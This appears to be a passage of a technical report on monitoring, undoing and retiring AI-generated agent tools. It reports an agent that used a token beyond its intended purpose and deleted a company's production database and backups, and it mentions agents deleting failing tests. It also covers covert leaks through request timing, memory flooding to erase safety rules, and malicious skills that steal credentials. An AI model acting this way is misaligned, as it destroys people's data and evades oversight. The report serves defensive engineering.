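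A failure in the monitoring system can also hold up good work. Zhang and colleagues stopped 90 runs just after they saved the correct result but before EffectMatch saved its verdict. Later processes did not continue in any of the 90 cases. Stopping is right when nobody can tell whether the result is good, but someone then has to check each one. Similarly, Kaptein and colleagues recommend blocking all actions if the system that applies the rules is unavailable and the organisation needs its guarantees to hold. An operator who does this needs a backup for the monitor, because any interruption to it will stop every agent.

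The monitor cannot detect some effects from the information it receives. The contracts of David and colleagues use the destination, type and size of a web request, but not its contents. Two requests can therefore look identical to the monitor even if one contains a password, unless the harness has declared the disclosure. A tool can also pass information through the timing of permitted requests. This is unlikely to happen by accident, but a hostile tool could do it deliberately.

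The monitor can miss other effects because they happen after the tool has run or inside an outside service. A tool might schedule a job for next week, or an outside service might forward the data it receives to another company. The monitor can block the tool from scheduling jobs, but it can't track data inside an outside service. For such services, Zhou and Zhang suggest combining the developer's description with trial runs and records of network traffic, and marking any effects that remain uncertain. When deciding which tasks may use the tool, an operator can assume that an uncertain effect could happen.

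## Undoing what a tool did

When a generated tool does damage, the operator has three separate jobs: removing the tool, restoring the state it changed, and offsetting its effects outside the system. Suppose a tool adds 20% tax to prices that already include tax. It changes 400 rows in a shop's database and emails the new price list to customers. Removing the tool prevents another run, but the 400 prices are still wrong. Restoring the rows corrects the database but not the lists in customers' mailboxes. The operator can send a correction, but some customers may already have bought elsewhere.

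Removing a tool is usually easy, but restoring the state it changed can be much harder, as it was in the September 2026 accident, which damaged the Git store as well as the live project. Removal starts with the quarantine described in the previous section, but the operator should keep the tool's code and run records because the repair may depend on them.

### What a checkpoint restores

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a system's state that an operator can restore. *Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines 12 agent systems that use checkpoints and groups them by what they save.

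| What the checkpoint saves | Examples | What it usually leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's conversation, progress and intermediate results | LangGraph, CrewAI | Files and running programs |
| Project files | Hermes, Cline | Running programs, and files outside the project |
| The files and memory of an isolated machine | E2B | Agent state stored elsewhere |

None of these checkpoints undoes changes in outside services, such as a bank or a mailbox. Some also have gaps in what they cover. Hermes, for example, skips files larger than 10 MB, so if a tool damages a large database file, there may be no copy to restore.

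Even when a restore works exactly as designed, the result can be wrong. Wu and colleagues describe five ways this happens:

- The checkpoint leaves something out. The agent's records say that it validated a settings file, but the file itself comes back from an old template.
- The restored parts come from different times. The conversation says that the tests passed, but the files date from before the fix.
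- The outside world has changed. An old list of recipients for confidential documents includes someone who has since left the company.
- The agent gets a different result the second time. A test that samples cases at random finds a fault before the restore and misses it afterwards.
- The agent loses track of an outside effect. It requests a cloud key, crashes before recording the key's identifier, and requests another after the restore. The first key still works, but nobody is tracking it.

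Such failures were common when 347 benchmark tasks were replayed on each of five systems, although the mix varied by system. After a restore, an operator should therefore discard stored test results and approvals and repeat the tests and approvals.

### Transactions, and compensation in reverse order

A database transaction needs no separate checkpoint, because the database can cancel the changes until it commits them (makes them permanent). EffectMatch discarded wrong results this way. But a long job inside one transaction makes other programs wait, and a transaction can't include a payment at an outside bank.

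In 1987, Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed a way to handle long jobs, which they called sagas. A saga divides a job into smaller transactions, *T*₁ to *T*ₙ, and pairs them with compensations. A compensation *C*ᵢ is a new transaction that offsets *T*ᵢ. If the job fails after *j* steps have committed, the system runs the compensations in reverse:

*T*₁, *T*₂, …, *T*ⱼ, *C*ⱼ, …, *C*₂, *C*₁

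Undoing a tool's steps in reverse order matters because later steps often depend on earlier ones. Suppose a tool creates a folder called "archive" and then moves a report into it. The undo moves the report out and then deletes the folder. If it deleted the folder first, it would delete the report too.

Compensation doesn't restore everything to how it was before. A refund leaves both the charge and the refund on the customer's statement, and a warehouse may have shipped the goods before the refund. Compensation can also fail halfway, so it should be safe to repeat.

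Chang and Geng (2026), in *Mnemosyne*, adapt these ideas to workflows that language models write. Their system treats every step that a model generates, including a repair, as a proposal. Ordinary code checks the proposal against written rules before anything becomes permanent. Three of the rules are directly useful for undoing a tool's work:

- A compensation can't remove something that later steps still need. For example, the system won't cancel a stock reservation while shipped items in the same order still depend on it.
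- Messages to outside services wait until the step that produced them has committed, so nobody receives a confirmation for a step that the system never accepted.
- A repair can't remove the evidence of the fault that prompted it. If a test fails, an agent can't "fix" the problem by deleting the test.

The system rejected every violation its benchmarks targeted and still admitted valid work. In a small trial, four language models proposed 40 repairs to workflows already under way. The system admitted 24 and rejected 16, and no invalid change became permanent. However, Chang and Geng count a change as valid if it satisfies the written rules, so the system doesn't catch dangers the rules leave out.

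Someone also has to supply the compensations. Ding and colleagues point out that an earlier saga system for agents assumed that compensations existed and that it could reconstruct the earlier state. An agent that generates a tool may have written neither an undo procedure nor any code to save the old state.

### Saving the old value first

In *EvoUndo*, Sah, Jain and colleagues (2026) studied whether a language model can write both a change to an agent's own harness and the procedure for undoing that change. The harness includes the agent's settings, prompts, tools, files and network connections.

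In the simplest example, a change raises a harness's timeout from 30 seconds to 60. Afterwards, the harness contains only the 60, so it would look the same if the old value had been 45. An undo procedure that reads only the current state must do the same thing in both cases, and will therefore be wrong in at least one. An instruction to "set the timeout back to 30" restores the old value only in harnesses that started at 30.

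The system therefore has to save the old value before the change. If *s* is the starting state, *m* is the change and *u* is the undo procedure, the recovered state is

*ŝ* = *u*(*m*(*s*), *w*(*s*), *R*)

where *w*(*s*) is the information saved beforehand and *R* is a set of receipts for anything the change created. In the example, *w*(*s*) contains the 30 and a note that the setting existed. If it didn't exist, the undo should delete the setting instead of restoring a value. The receipts are necessary because some information doesn't exist beforehand. For example, a network connection gets its identifier only when the change opens it, and the undo needs that identifier to close it.

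Undoing a change to a timeout requires saving only the old value, but restoring a deleted file requires having saved the whole file. Version 3 of the clean-up script therefore moves files to a holding folder instead of deleting them.

### Recovery from varied starting states

An undo procedure that works once may only suit the state in which someone tested it. Sah and colleagues therefore define recovery over a range of starting states. In the notation of the earlier sections, a change is recoverable if the model can supply *w*, *u* and a set of declared effects *D* such that

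Pr[*ŝ* ≃ *s* and *E*(*m*, *s*) ⊆ *D*] ≥ 0.85

for starting states drawn from a chosen distribution. Here *E*(*m*, *s*) is the set of effects that the change has when it starts from *s*. The symbol ≃ means that the recovered state matches the original in every respect that matters, ignoring details such as file timestamps. Anything outside the declared effects has to match strictly, so an undo that restores the timeout but damages a prompt fails.

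The main experiment tested each undo procedure in 50 simulated states. The model could use the results from ten development states to improve its procedure. The other 40 states were for the admission decision. Half of these varied ordinary details, such as whether a tool already existed, and half had structural differences, such as unfamiliar settings or network addresses already in use.

The model gpt-oss-120b attempted each of 600 tasks once. It produced 478 useful changes, but 197 of them (41%) failed the recovery test. Recovery failures occurred in 75 of the 100 tasks that changed middleware, the chain of steps that each request passes through, but in none of the 100 that changed simple settings. Undoing a middleware change means restoring the order of the chain as well as its contents.

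### Why repeated attempts did not help

Sah and colleagues then asked the model to repair the 197 failures. It could change the saved information, the undo procedure and the declared effects, but not the useful change. It repaired none of them, with up to four attempts per failure and four styles of feedback. Generating new procedures without feedback repaired six.

The same four styles of feedback had repaired between 84% and 97.5% of 120 faults that the researchers planted. Planted faults can therefore make a repair method look much better than it is, and the results of other systems in this report that were tested this way may be inflated too.

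Most of the 197 failures occurred because the basic language in which the model had to write the undo lacked the necessary commands. It could restore settings, prompts, tools and the rules for choosing a model for each request, but not the order of a list, the contents of a file or a network connection. The model therefore could not write a correct undo for changes to these, however much feedback it received.

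To measure this, Sah and colleagues built an oracle, a program that constructs an undo without a language model. For each operation in a change, it saves the old value and picks the matching undo command. It then runs the undo commands in reverse order. The oracle could undo 48 of the 197 changes in the basic language, and 191 in a richer language that included the missing commands. It failed on the other six because of shortcuts in its design, so those changes may still be recoverable.

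The model also improved when it had the richer language or more detailed feedback, which listed the exact items the undo had failed to restore and the order of the original effects.

| Undo language | Feedback | Of the 48 the oracle could undo in the basic language | Of the 143 it could undo only in the richer one | Of all 197 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | General | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Basic | Detailed | 38 | 0 | 38 |
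| Richer | General | 38 | 142 | 180 |
| Richer | Detailed | 34 | 133 | 167 |

With the richer language and general feedback, 461 of the 478 useful changes had a working undo, up from 281. Detailed feedback slightly worsened the results in the richer language, but this may be specific to the model. In a smaller replication with Qwen3.8-27B, detailed feedback helped in both languages, although in the richer one its benefit for the harder group of changes was uncertain. With the richer language and general feedback, Qwen repaired only 18 of 48 harder changes, whereas gpt-oss-120b repaired 47 of the same 48.

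The oracle may be the most useful part of this work for an operator. Its score isn't directly comparable with the model's because it had privileged access to the evaluation. But its method is simple, and a harness could apply it to any generated tool that uses only a fixed set of operations, each with a known inverse. The operator wouldn't need to trust a model to write the undo, and would learn before the first run if a tool needs an operation with no inverse.

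### Detecting effects that the declaration leaves out

An undo can reverse only known changes, so EvoUndo looks for effects beyond the declared ones. It compares the harness before and after the change, adds any effects recorded in the execution log, and rejects the candidate if it finds an effect outside *D*.

Sah and colleagues tested this on 300 changes whose declarations deliberately left out at least one effect. The check detected all 300 and raised no false alarms on 300 matching changes with complete declarations. This is a good result for a simulated harness where the check can examine all the state. It doesn't show whether the check would detect effects on outside services or on programs the harness doesn't manage.

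### How strong the admission test is

To pass, an undo procedure has to succeed in all ten development states and then do well enough in each group of 20 admission states. For each group, Sah and colleagues calculated a lower limit on the success rate,

*p* − 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

where *p* is the observed success rate and *n* is 20, and required it to be at least 0.85. This is the Wald interval, a common approximation that works badly with small samples and success rates near 100%.

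| Successes out of 20 | Wald lower limit | Wilson lower limit | Passes the Wald rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.00 | 0.84 | Yes |
| 19 | 0.85 | 0.76 | Yes |
| 18 | 0.77 | 0.70 | No |

With 20 successes in 20 trials, the term under the square root is zero, so the formula gives a lower limit of 100%, but 20 trials can't prove that the undo never fails. The Wilson interval, which Zep uses for its maturity tiers, gives a lower limit of 20/(20 + 3.84), or about 0.84. That is just below the threshold, so a perfect score on one group of 20 would not pass, and it would take 22 successes in 22 trials to do so.

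Sah and colleagues first described their rule as a Wilson interval and later corrected that description. When they then combined the two groups into 40 states and applied a Wilson interval to the total, every recorded decision stayed the same. A candidate with 19 successes in each group would have passed the original rule and failed the combined one, but no such candidate occurred.

This check is reassuring about the reported counts, but they did it after seeing the results. Combining the groups also gives a lower limit on the average success rate across ordinary and unusual states, while the original rule was meant to set a minimum for each. Even with a perfect score on the 20 unusual states, the Wilson lower limit for that group is 0.84. The model also received summaries of the admission results between attempts, so those states weren't fully hidden from it.

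A second experiment avoided this problem. It used 300 new tasks and judged each undo in a hidden test of 100 states, about which the model received no feedback. Of the 179 candidates that passed in two development states, 30 (16.8%) failed the hidden test. None of the 105 that passed in 20 development states failed it. The variety of states also mattered. The failure rate was 11.6% for candidates that passed in ten similar development states and 6.0% for those that passed in ten diverse ones.

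With 20 development states, the stricter test also rejected 47 undo procedures that met the hidden standard. It required a perfect score, and an undo procedure that works in 96% of states has a 56% chance of failing at least once in 20 tries.

Even a correctly measured undo success rate of 85% may be too low for some tools. If a tool does damage in 1% of uses and its undo fails 15% of the time, about 0.15% of uses leave lasting damage, assuming the two failures are independent. But they may share a cause. For instance, a full disk could make a tool fail halfway and also prevent the undo from writing the old files back. The trials should therefore test the undo under the conditions that made the tool fail.

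### When a plain snapshot works better

Saving and restoring the affected state is often simpler than writing an undo procedure. Sah and colleagues compared three methods on 300 tasks. In each task, one change to the harness was followed by a second, legitimate one, and the aim was to undo the first and keep the second.

| Method | Second change in a different part of the harness | Second change in the same part |
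|---|---|---|
| Restore a full snapshot | 0 of 300 | 0 of 300 |
| Restore only what the first change affected | 300 of 300 | 159 of 300 |
| Run the EvoUndo procedure | 243 of 300 | 131 of 300 |

The full snapshot always failed because it erased the second change. Restoring a whole database from last night's copy causes the same problem, since it erases every order from today. Restoring only the affected parts worked best, and EvoUndo didn't succeed on any task where this simpler method failed.

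Both selective methods did much worse when the two changes affected the same part. Suppose a faulty tool adds an item to a list, and a colleague then adds another. Restoring the list saved before the tool ran removes both items. Undoing a change soon after it happens reduces this risk because fewer people will have built on it. Limiting how many tools can write to the same file or table also helps.

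Sah and colleagues acknowledge that the snapshot is the stronger method in these tests. EvoUndo might be more useful where nobody can save and restore the old state directly, as with an open network connection, but they haven't shown this. All the tests used a simulated in-memory harness. The comparison also covers only the final state, so it would not detect an undo that briefly switched off a safety check and then restored it.

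### Restoring an agent can repeat its actions

Effects outside the agent cause a different problem, because restoring the agent can make things worse. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks an agent to send Bob 500 dollars. The agent creates a random reference number, and the bank completes the transfer. The agent then crashes while getting a receipt, and the framework restores it to a checkpoint from just before the transfer. The restored agent has no record of the payment, so it creates a new reference number and sends Bob another 500 dollars.

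The bank can recognise a repeated request only if the retry uses the same reference number, as it would in a well-written ordinary program. A language model may write a different request each time, even at the setting meant to make its output most predictable, because of small rounding differences in the hardware. Storing the payment steps as a script doesn't solve the problem if the script generates a new random reference number on each run.

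Zheng and colleagues tested whether restoring an agent can cause duplicate payments, using Claude Code with the model Qwen3-32B and a simulated bank. All ten runs with a restore produced a duplicate payment, and none of the ten without one did. Restoring an agent can also bring back a single-use approval that the agent has already used. A simulated service that checked only whether the approval was genuine accepted the reused approval in both attempts. When the service kept a list of used approvals, it rejected every reuse.

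They also surveyed 12 agent frameworks, including LangGraph, CrewAI, Google ADK and Claude Code. Users had reported problems with repeated or leftover effects in all 12, such as emails that CrewAI sent twice and duplicate charges in n8n. None guarantees that a tool call takes effect exactly once. The survey doesn't show how often these problems happen, because it counts bug reports rather than failures per run.

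Their proposed remedy, also called ACRFence, sits between the agent and its tools and keeps a log of every irreversible call. After a restore, a small language model compares each new call with the log:

1. If the new call has the same purpose as an earlier one, the system returns the recorded reply without running the call again.
2. If the purpose is different, for example because the recipient has changed, the system blocks the call and shows the earlier record. The agent can continue only by explicitly starting a new branch of work.
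3. If the call would reuse a spent approval, the system informs the agent before it tries.

Zheng and colleagues haven't built or tested this remedy, and the comparison could make two kinds of mistake. If the user does owe Bob two $500 payments, the system might treat the second as a repeat and never send it. If the model misses a real repeat, the system sends the payment twice.

For a known type of payment, an operator can simply have the harness create the reference number from something fixed, such as the invoice number, and store it outside the agent's checkpoint. After a restore, the tool must reuse that number so the bank can recognise the repeated payment. This works only if the bank checks for repeated reference numbers, but it doesn't depend on a model's judgment.

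### The PocketOS deletion

Backups can also fail simply because the tool can delete them. In April 2026, a coding agent running in the code editor Cursor with an Anthropic model deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for rental businesses. According to Techzine, the agent was working in a test environment when it had a problem with login details and tried to fix it by itself. It used an access token that was meant for a limited purpose but carried broad permissions at Railway, the company that hosted the database.

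The command was a single web request to delete a storage volume, as Abdelwahab shows in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, a post on Railway's blog. The backups were on the same volume, so the request deleted them too. Techzine reports that the newest remaining restore point was months old and that PocketOS could not fully recover its recent data.

That turned out to be too pessimistic. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data back* (2026) reports that Railway restored the data, apparently in full. In a Railway support thread, *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a customer attributes the recovery to copies that Railway keeps elsewhere in case of disaster.

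Other customers can't count on the same help. In another thread, *Undo Agent wiped my production database in error*, denseflux describes losing a database after Railway's own agent mistakenly connected a new program to it. Railway's support bot replied that the company doesn't restore data after user-initiated actions of this kind.

The PocketOS case also shows that whether an effect is reversible can depend on how a tool requests it. Railway already kept volumes for 48 hours after a user deleted them through its website, but it deleted them immediately when the request came through its API. Tom's Hardware reports that Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to the API. The delay helps only if someone notices the deletion in time and the agent can't end the delay early.

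An operator should therefore keep at least one backup that the tool's permissions don't reach. Railway's documentation recommends three kinds of protection for a production database: regular snapshots of the volume, a continuous log that can recreate the database as it was at any moment in a set period, and exported copies stored elsewhere. The log is especially useful after a faulty tool has run, because it can recreate the database as it was just before the first bad change. The operator can then copy back only the affected rows and keep the later orders.

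### Deciding what to require before execution

Most agent systems won't provide these protections. In their survey of 435 works on agents that keep information between tasks, Ding and colleagues found only 27 that offer any way to roll back decisions affected by stored state. None of the 27 reports how often recovery succeeds or what resources it requires. The count is a rough estimate, but the researchers searched specifically for work on rollback, which should have made it look more common than it is.

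Operators can measure recovery for their own systems with a drill. They run the tool on a copy of the system, pretend it has done damage, and carry out the whole recovery, recording how much recent work is lost and how long it takes. PocketOS would have learned from a drill that its newest separate backup was months old.

An operator must prepare differently for different kinds of effects. Kovalenko and Redchych group payments, sent emails and deletions together as effects that nobody can take back. For planning a recovery, it helps to separate effects that a new action can offset from those that nothing can offset. The same kind of effect can fall in either group, depending on the circumstances. A deleted file can be restored only if a separate backup exists. A refund can offset a mistaken charge to a customer, but recovering a mistaken payment needs the recipient's cooperation.

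Many tools have more than one kind of effect. In the example of the wrong prices, the tool changed database rows, which is reversible, and sent emails, which isn't. It should change the rows first and send the emails only after a person or an automated check has approved the new prices. If the prices fail the check, the operator only has to restore the rows. When nobody knows which kind of effect a tool might have, the operator should apply the requirements for irreversible effects until trials or tighter permissions rule them out.

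| Kind of effect | Examples | Required before execution |
|---|---|---|
| Reversible: the operator can restore the earlier state | Changing a setting, moving a file, updating a row in the operator's own database | A saved copy of the old state that the tool can't change or delete; an undo procedure tested from varied starting states; a way to keep later legitimate changes |
| Compensable: a new action can offset the effect, but not erase it | Charging a customer, placing an order, booking a room | A compensation for each step, and confirmation that the outside service allows it; a fixed reference number for retries; a record stored outside the agent's checkpoint; a limit on the total amount |
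| Irreversible: nothing can restore the earlier state or adequately offset the effect | Disclosing customer data, emailing a confidential file, deleting the only copy of a file | A person's approval of the exact action and target; a draft or delay if the service offers one; refusal if nobody can establish what the action will affect |

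## Retiring a tool

Retiring a tool means ending its use and dealing with whatever depends on it or remains from its runs. If an operator forgets about a tool, its permissions and scheduled jobs stay in place, and agents can still find and run it.

### Reasons to retire a tool

| Reason | Typical evidence | Tasks already using the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | The tool has a damaging or undeclared effect | Halt them |
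| A changed environment | A service changes its data format, or someone moves the files | Halt any that could write or send something wrong |
| A better version | The new version passes its own trials and the regression check | Let them finish |
| Disuse | Nobody has called the tool for longer than its task's usual cycle | There are none |
| A model that no longer needs it | The agent does the job equally well without the tool | Let them finish |

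Whether disuse justifies retiring a tool depends on how often its task comes up. A tool for closing the year's accounts, for example, should be idle for eleven months. But an unused tool can still affect the agent. *skills registry threat models* (2026) points out that most agent software puts the description of every installed skill into the model's prompt on every turn. A hostile description can therefore influence the agent even if nobody uses the skill, and an outdated one can lead the agent to pick the wrong tool.

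### Separating harmful skills from learned ones

A skill's success record can be as misleading as its usage count. A successful task may have used several skills, only one of which mattered, and a skill that agents use mainly on hard tasks will have a poor record even if it is good. *Trackable Skill Library Lifecycle Management for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes TrackRL, which manages a skill library during model training and addresses both problems by withholding skills at random. Its skills are short written advice, not code, so the method is more relevant to generated tools than the exact results are.

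TrackRL attempts each task eight times. For each skill that it selects, a virtual coin toss decides whether a particular attempt receives the skill, except in a few attempts that always go without. The system then calculates

*d* = (success rate with the skill) − (success rate without it)

If three of four attempts succeed with the skill and one of four without it, *d* is 0.5. Task difficulty can't explain the gap, because all eight attempts are at the same task. Separate coin tosses for each skill also keep a useless skill from consistently getting credit for a useful one. The skill's utility, *u*, is an average of *d* over many tasks, with more weight on recent and larger comparisons.

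A utility near zero could mean that the advice never worked, or that the model has learned to manage without it. TrackRL distinguishes these with a second measure, mastery (*m*), which is the model's estimated success rate when the system selects the skill but withholds it. The rules are:

- Remove a skill as harmful if *u* + 2 × SE(*u*) < 0.
- Retire a skill as learned if *u* ≤ 0 and *m* − 2 × SE(*m*) is at least 0.5 and at least *b*.

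SE is the standard error, which measures an estimate's uncertainty, and *b* is the model's success rate on the same type of task without advice about the task as a whole. The rule for learned skills covers only whole-task advice, because when an attempt succeeds without advice about a single step, that step may not have mattered.

Neither rule applies until a skill has been through ten comparisons, which protects new skills from a few unlucky results. TrackRL also has a size limit, but it will exceed that limit rather than evict a protected skill. A learned skill can return if the model starts failing without it. The system keeps harmful skills from returning by rejecting any new skill whose text is too similar to one on its list of harmful skills.

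In one run, TrackRL removed a skill as harmful when its utility reached −0.11. It retired another after mastery rose from 0.5 to 0.97 while utility stayed at zero. A third still had a utility of 0.07 after 310 comparisons, so TrackRL kept it.

Zhu and colleagues tested the system on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks. The trained model succeeded in 78.1% of games with the library and 72.7% without it. When the system never removed skills, the success rates fell to 71.9% with the library and 53.1% without it. Each figure comes from 128 games, so the drop with the library could be chance, but the drop without it is probably too large for that. Zhu and colleagues suggest that keeping every skill leaves the model dependent on advice. An operator who isn't training the model probably won't see the same benefit from removing skills.

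The reasons for removal depended on the model's starting ability. Starting from the standard model, TrackRL retired 14 skills it classed as learned and deleted 497 others, mostly to stay within the size limit. Starting from a model that had already trained on demonstrations, it retired 33 as learned and deleted nine.

For generated tools, the main problem is that "harmful" here means only that a skill lowers the success rate. A clean-up script that completes every task but deletes a colleague's files could have a high utility. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that a harmful skill stays in the library until enough evidence accumulates, and that real deployments need checks that take effect sooner. An operator should therefore quarantine a tool after one damaging effect, and use statistics like these only to decide whether a safe tool is still useful.

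A person should also be able to lift a permanent ban if further trials show that the tool was sound. Even when a skill has no effect, its estimate will fall below the harmful threshold in a few percent of checks, and TrackRL repeats these checks.

### Testing whether a stored tool still helps

An operator can make a similar comparison by running the agent from the same saved state with and without the tool. Ban, Yang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Artifact-to-Capability* with 1,876 saved positions from Gomoku, a board game won by the first player to get five stones in a row. A program listed the acceptable moves in each position.

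The three systems tested, which all store what they learn, showed the usual signs of progress: they stored more items, the items changed their behaviour, and their scores rose. Closer tests revealed a different problem in each.

Reflexion stores written lessons. The lessons changed its moves in 59.8% to 78.2% of the positions from real games, but two runs without lessons also differed in 46.7% of positions. Its score rose only because it made fewer illegal moves. Its choices among legal moves did not improve in any of 12 tests.

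Voyager, adapted from the Minecraft agent, stores small programs. Its later programs led to acceptable moves in 459 positions where it had previously failed, and to failures in 73 where it had succeeded. But in 20 complete games it missed every chance to win in one move, because the script that chose between its programs blocked the opponent first and never got to the winning move. These games show that good parts can work badly together, but they are weaker evidence than their number suggests because they followed only four different sequences of moves.

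DGM rewrites its own strategy code. An early version gained 522 positions and lost 139 compared with the original. Two later versions only lost positions, and the last one hardly changed the moves, although DGM's own score roughly doubled between its first and last versions.

The same approach would work for a generated tool. The operator replays stored trials with and without the tool, counts the tasks gained and lost, and compares the unwanted effects. Running the version without the tool twice shows how much results vary by chance. The rest of the library should be present, since Voyager's fault appeared only when its programs ran together. Real tasks rarely have correct answers as clear as Gomoku's, so the operator will usually need more runs.

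The result applies only to the model tested. *Harnessing LLM Agents with Skill Programs* (Liu, Ming and colleagues, 2026) describes HASP, whose skills are programs that intervene when an agent is about to make a familiar mistake. After further training, two of these programs never activated on cases that had previously triggered them, while one that breaks complex questions into parts was still needed. A tool retired because a strong model can manage without it may be useful again if the operator switches to a cheaper model, so the retirement record should name the model tested.

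### How pruning can remove safety checks

Suppose an agent has a small tool that checks a folder for links leading outside it before a clean-up script runs. Usually the tool finds none and only adds two seconds to the task. When it finds one, it stops the script and the task fails.

A rule based on task success could wrongly remove this check. If the check never finds a link, its utility is zero and the agent succeeds without it, so TrackRL's rules could retire it as something the agent has already learned. If it often finds links, it lowers the success rate, so the same rules could remove it as harmful and reject similar checks in future.

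The check may still be worth having. If it prevents damage in one of every 1,000 uses, and the damage would take 600 minutes to repair, it saves an average of 36 seconds per use. But there is a 74% chance that none of 300 uses involves a dangerous link, so an evaluation of that length would usually record only the time the check takes.

Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* that a system that selects an agent's memories by task performance may gradually discard a memory such as "do not execute user-provided code without sandboxing", because it has little relevance to most tasks. An attacker could speed this up by adding many near-copies, so that the system merges or deletes the original. Later versions of the agent would have no record of the rule unless someone put it back. Lin and colleagues also warn that a dangerous tool may stay in the library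 because it is useful.

This is an argument rather than a measured result. As evidence that safety can decline this way, Lin and colleagues cite Shao and colleagues' work on agents that accumulate memories of completed tasks. Applying the argument to safety tools requires a further inference, but the calculation above shows how safety could decline without an attacker.

An operator can exempt safety checks from automatic pruning, merging and size limits, so that only a named person can retire them. To decide whether to keep a check, the operator would plant the fault it is meant to catch, such as a link out of the folder, and confirm that the check still catches it, rather than measure task success. The named person could retire the check if another control, such as narrower permissions, stopped the same planted faults.

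Protected status keeps a check in the library but doesn't make an agent use it, so the harness should run the check automatically. The agent must not be able to grant the status, or it could protect any tool. A protected check that wrongly blocks good work will stay until someone reviews it, so every protected check needs a review date.

### Disabling or deleting

HASP keeps old versions of its skill programs on disk so that people can replay earlier runs, but loads only the newest version of each. *Diviner* (Ghosh, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of the same name at Meta that investigates the causes of outages. Operators can disable a skill so that future investigations don't select it, without changing the records of past ones. When Diviner loads a workflow, it also checks that every skill the workflow names exists and is enabled, which reveals any workflow that depends on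 a retired skill.

Disabling a tool rather than deleting it lets the operator reverse a mistaken retirement, reproduce an old fault and find out which runs used the tool. If a system always loads the highest-numbered version on disk, deleting version 3 may make version 2 active again.

A disabled tool is still a file, and an agent with a shell may be able to find and run it, so the operator should move it to an archive that agents can't read. Before archiving it, the operator should delete any passwords and unneeded personal data. Zhu and colleagues note that skills drawn from past tasks can contain sensitive data from those tasks. A script can too, for example if its code includes a customer's details.

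Disabling a tool may not stop tasks that have already started from using it. Diviner, for example, checks requests against a snapshot of its registry, and a task could be working from an old snapshot. Checking for this matters more with a tool that makes payments than with Diviner, which only advises people.

### The retirement procedure

1. Disable the tool's digest so that the harness refuses every new call.
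2. List the running tasks that use the tool, and let them finish or halt them. Halt them between steps where possible.
3. Find the composites that call the tool, the programs that use its output, and any copies in workspaces, containers and backups.
4. Revoke the tool's credentials at the service that issued them. Deleting a key from the operator's own store doesn't stop anyone else who has a copy.
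5. Remove its scheduled jobs, startup programs, temporary files, rented machines and unneeded accounts.
6. Archive a copy that nobody can run, together with the admission record, the trial results and the run records.
7. Add a test that will detect the same fault in any replacement.

If a tool is harmful, operators should revoke its credentials immediately after disabling its digest, because this also cuts off copies that nobody has found yet. This is easier if each tool has its own credentials, since revoking a shared key would stop other tools too. Operators should store the list of retired digests separately from the library. Otherwise, restoring the library from a backup made before the tool was retired could also restore the tool's approval.

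### Retiring an exchange-rate tool

Suppose a tool called get_rates uses an access token to download exchange rates and saves them in rates.csv. A scheduled job runs it every night. A composite called send_invoices also calls it, converts prices from dollars to euros, and emails the invoices.

The service starts quoting dollars per euro instead of euros per dollar. The rate changes from 0.80 to 1.25, so a $1,000 invoice comes out as €1,250 instead of €800. The tool's code and digest haven't changed, but the tool is no longer safe to use. The operator notices after send_invoices has sent 12 of 40 invoices.

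| Item | Action | How to confirm it worked |
|---|---|---|
| get_rates | Disable its digest | The harness refuses a test call |
| The running invoice task | Halt it before the next email | The mail log shows no further invoices |
| send_invoices | Suspend it until it passes trials with a replacement | The harness refuses a test call |
| The access token | Revoke it at the exchange-rate service | The service rejects a test request |
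| The nightly job | Delete it | Nothing tries to update the rates that night |
| rates.csv | Move it to the archive | Programs that need it stop with an error |

Disabling get_rates in the library may not stop the nightly job, which could be running its own copy of the script. Other programs may also depend on the tool without calling it, such as a sales dashboard that reads rates.csv directly. Searching the code for "get_rates" would miss the dashboard, but a record of which programs read the file would reveal it. After the operator revokes the token, rejected requests can also help locate forgotten copies, if the service reports them. The 12 customers will need corrected invoices, and sending those is part of compensation.

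The operator also has to stop an agent from writing the same faulty tool again. Blocking the old name or digest won't prevent this, because a new script can have a different name and digest. Comparing the text, as TrackRL does, can catch a close copy but may also reject a repaired version that differs by only one line.

A test of the tool's behaviour works better. The operator stores the exchange-rate service's new reply and requires any tool that uses the service to convert $1,000 into €800 when given that reply. To cover one-off scripts as well, the operator can allow access to the service only through approved tools.

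### Copies that a registry can't remove

Retirement is harder when other people have installed copies. In August 2026, the security company Zenity (2026) said it had found dozens of malicious skills in public registries, designed to steal data, install malware or change an agent's settings. It announced a service for detecting such skills at the same time, so it had a commercial interest in the problem.

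One campaign used skills.sh, a registry run by the cloud company Vercel. The Next Web's *Malicious AI ‘skills’ turned agents into credential thieves, at scale* reports that attackers copied real skills under similar names, waited for people to download them, and only then made them malicious. One family of skills had more than 1.7 million installs, although Zenity stresses that this counts downloads, not separate victims. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reports that Vercel and Microsoft removed the malicious skills, but that manual removal is still necessary. Removing a skill from a registry prevents new downloads but does not delete installed copies.

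Deleting the installed copy may not be enough either. Snyk's *Inside the 'clawdhub' Malicious Campaign* describes a skill that had 7,743 downloads by the time a marketplace removed it in February 2026, one day after a Snyk researcher identified it. The skill's instructions involved fetching and running a script from an outside server, so anyone who had followed them would also need to look for whatever the script installed.

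The operator of a private library can block a retired tool more effectively than a public registry can. If every harness checks a central list of approved digests before each run, removing the tool's digest blocks all unmodified copies that agents call through a harness. It won't block a copy that someone runs directly from a shell, and a machine that is offline may keep using an old list. A harness's stored list should therefore expire after a short time, such as an hour. Until the harness gets a new list, it should not run any tool that can delete data, spend money or send messages.
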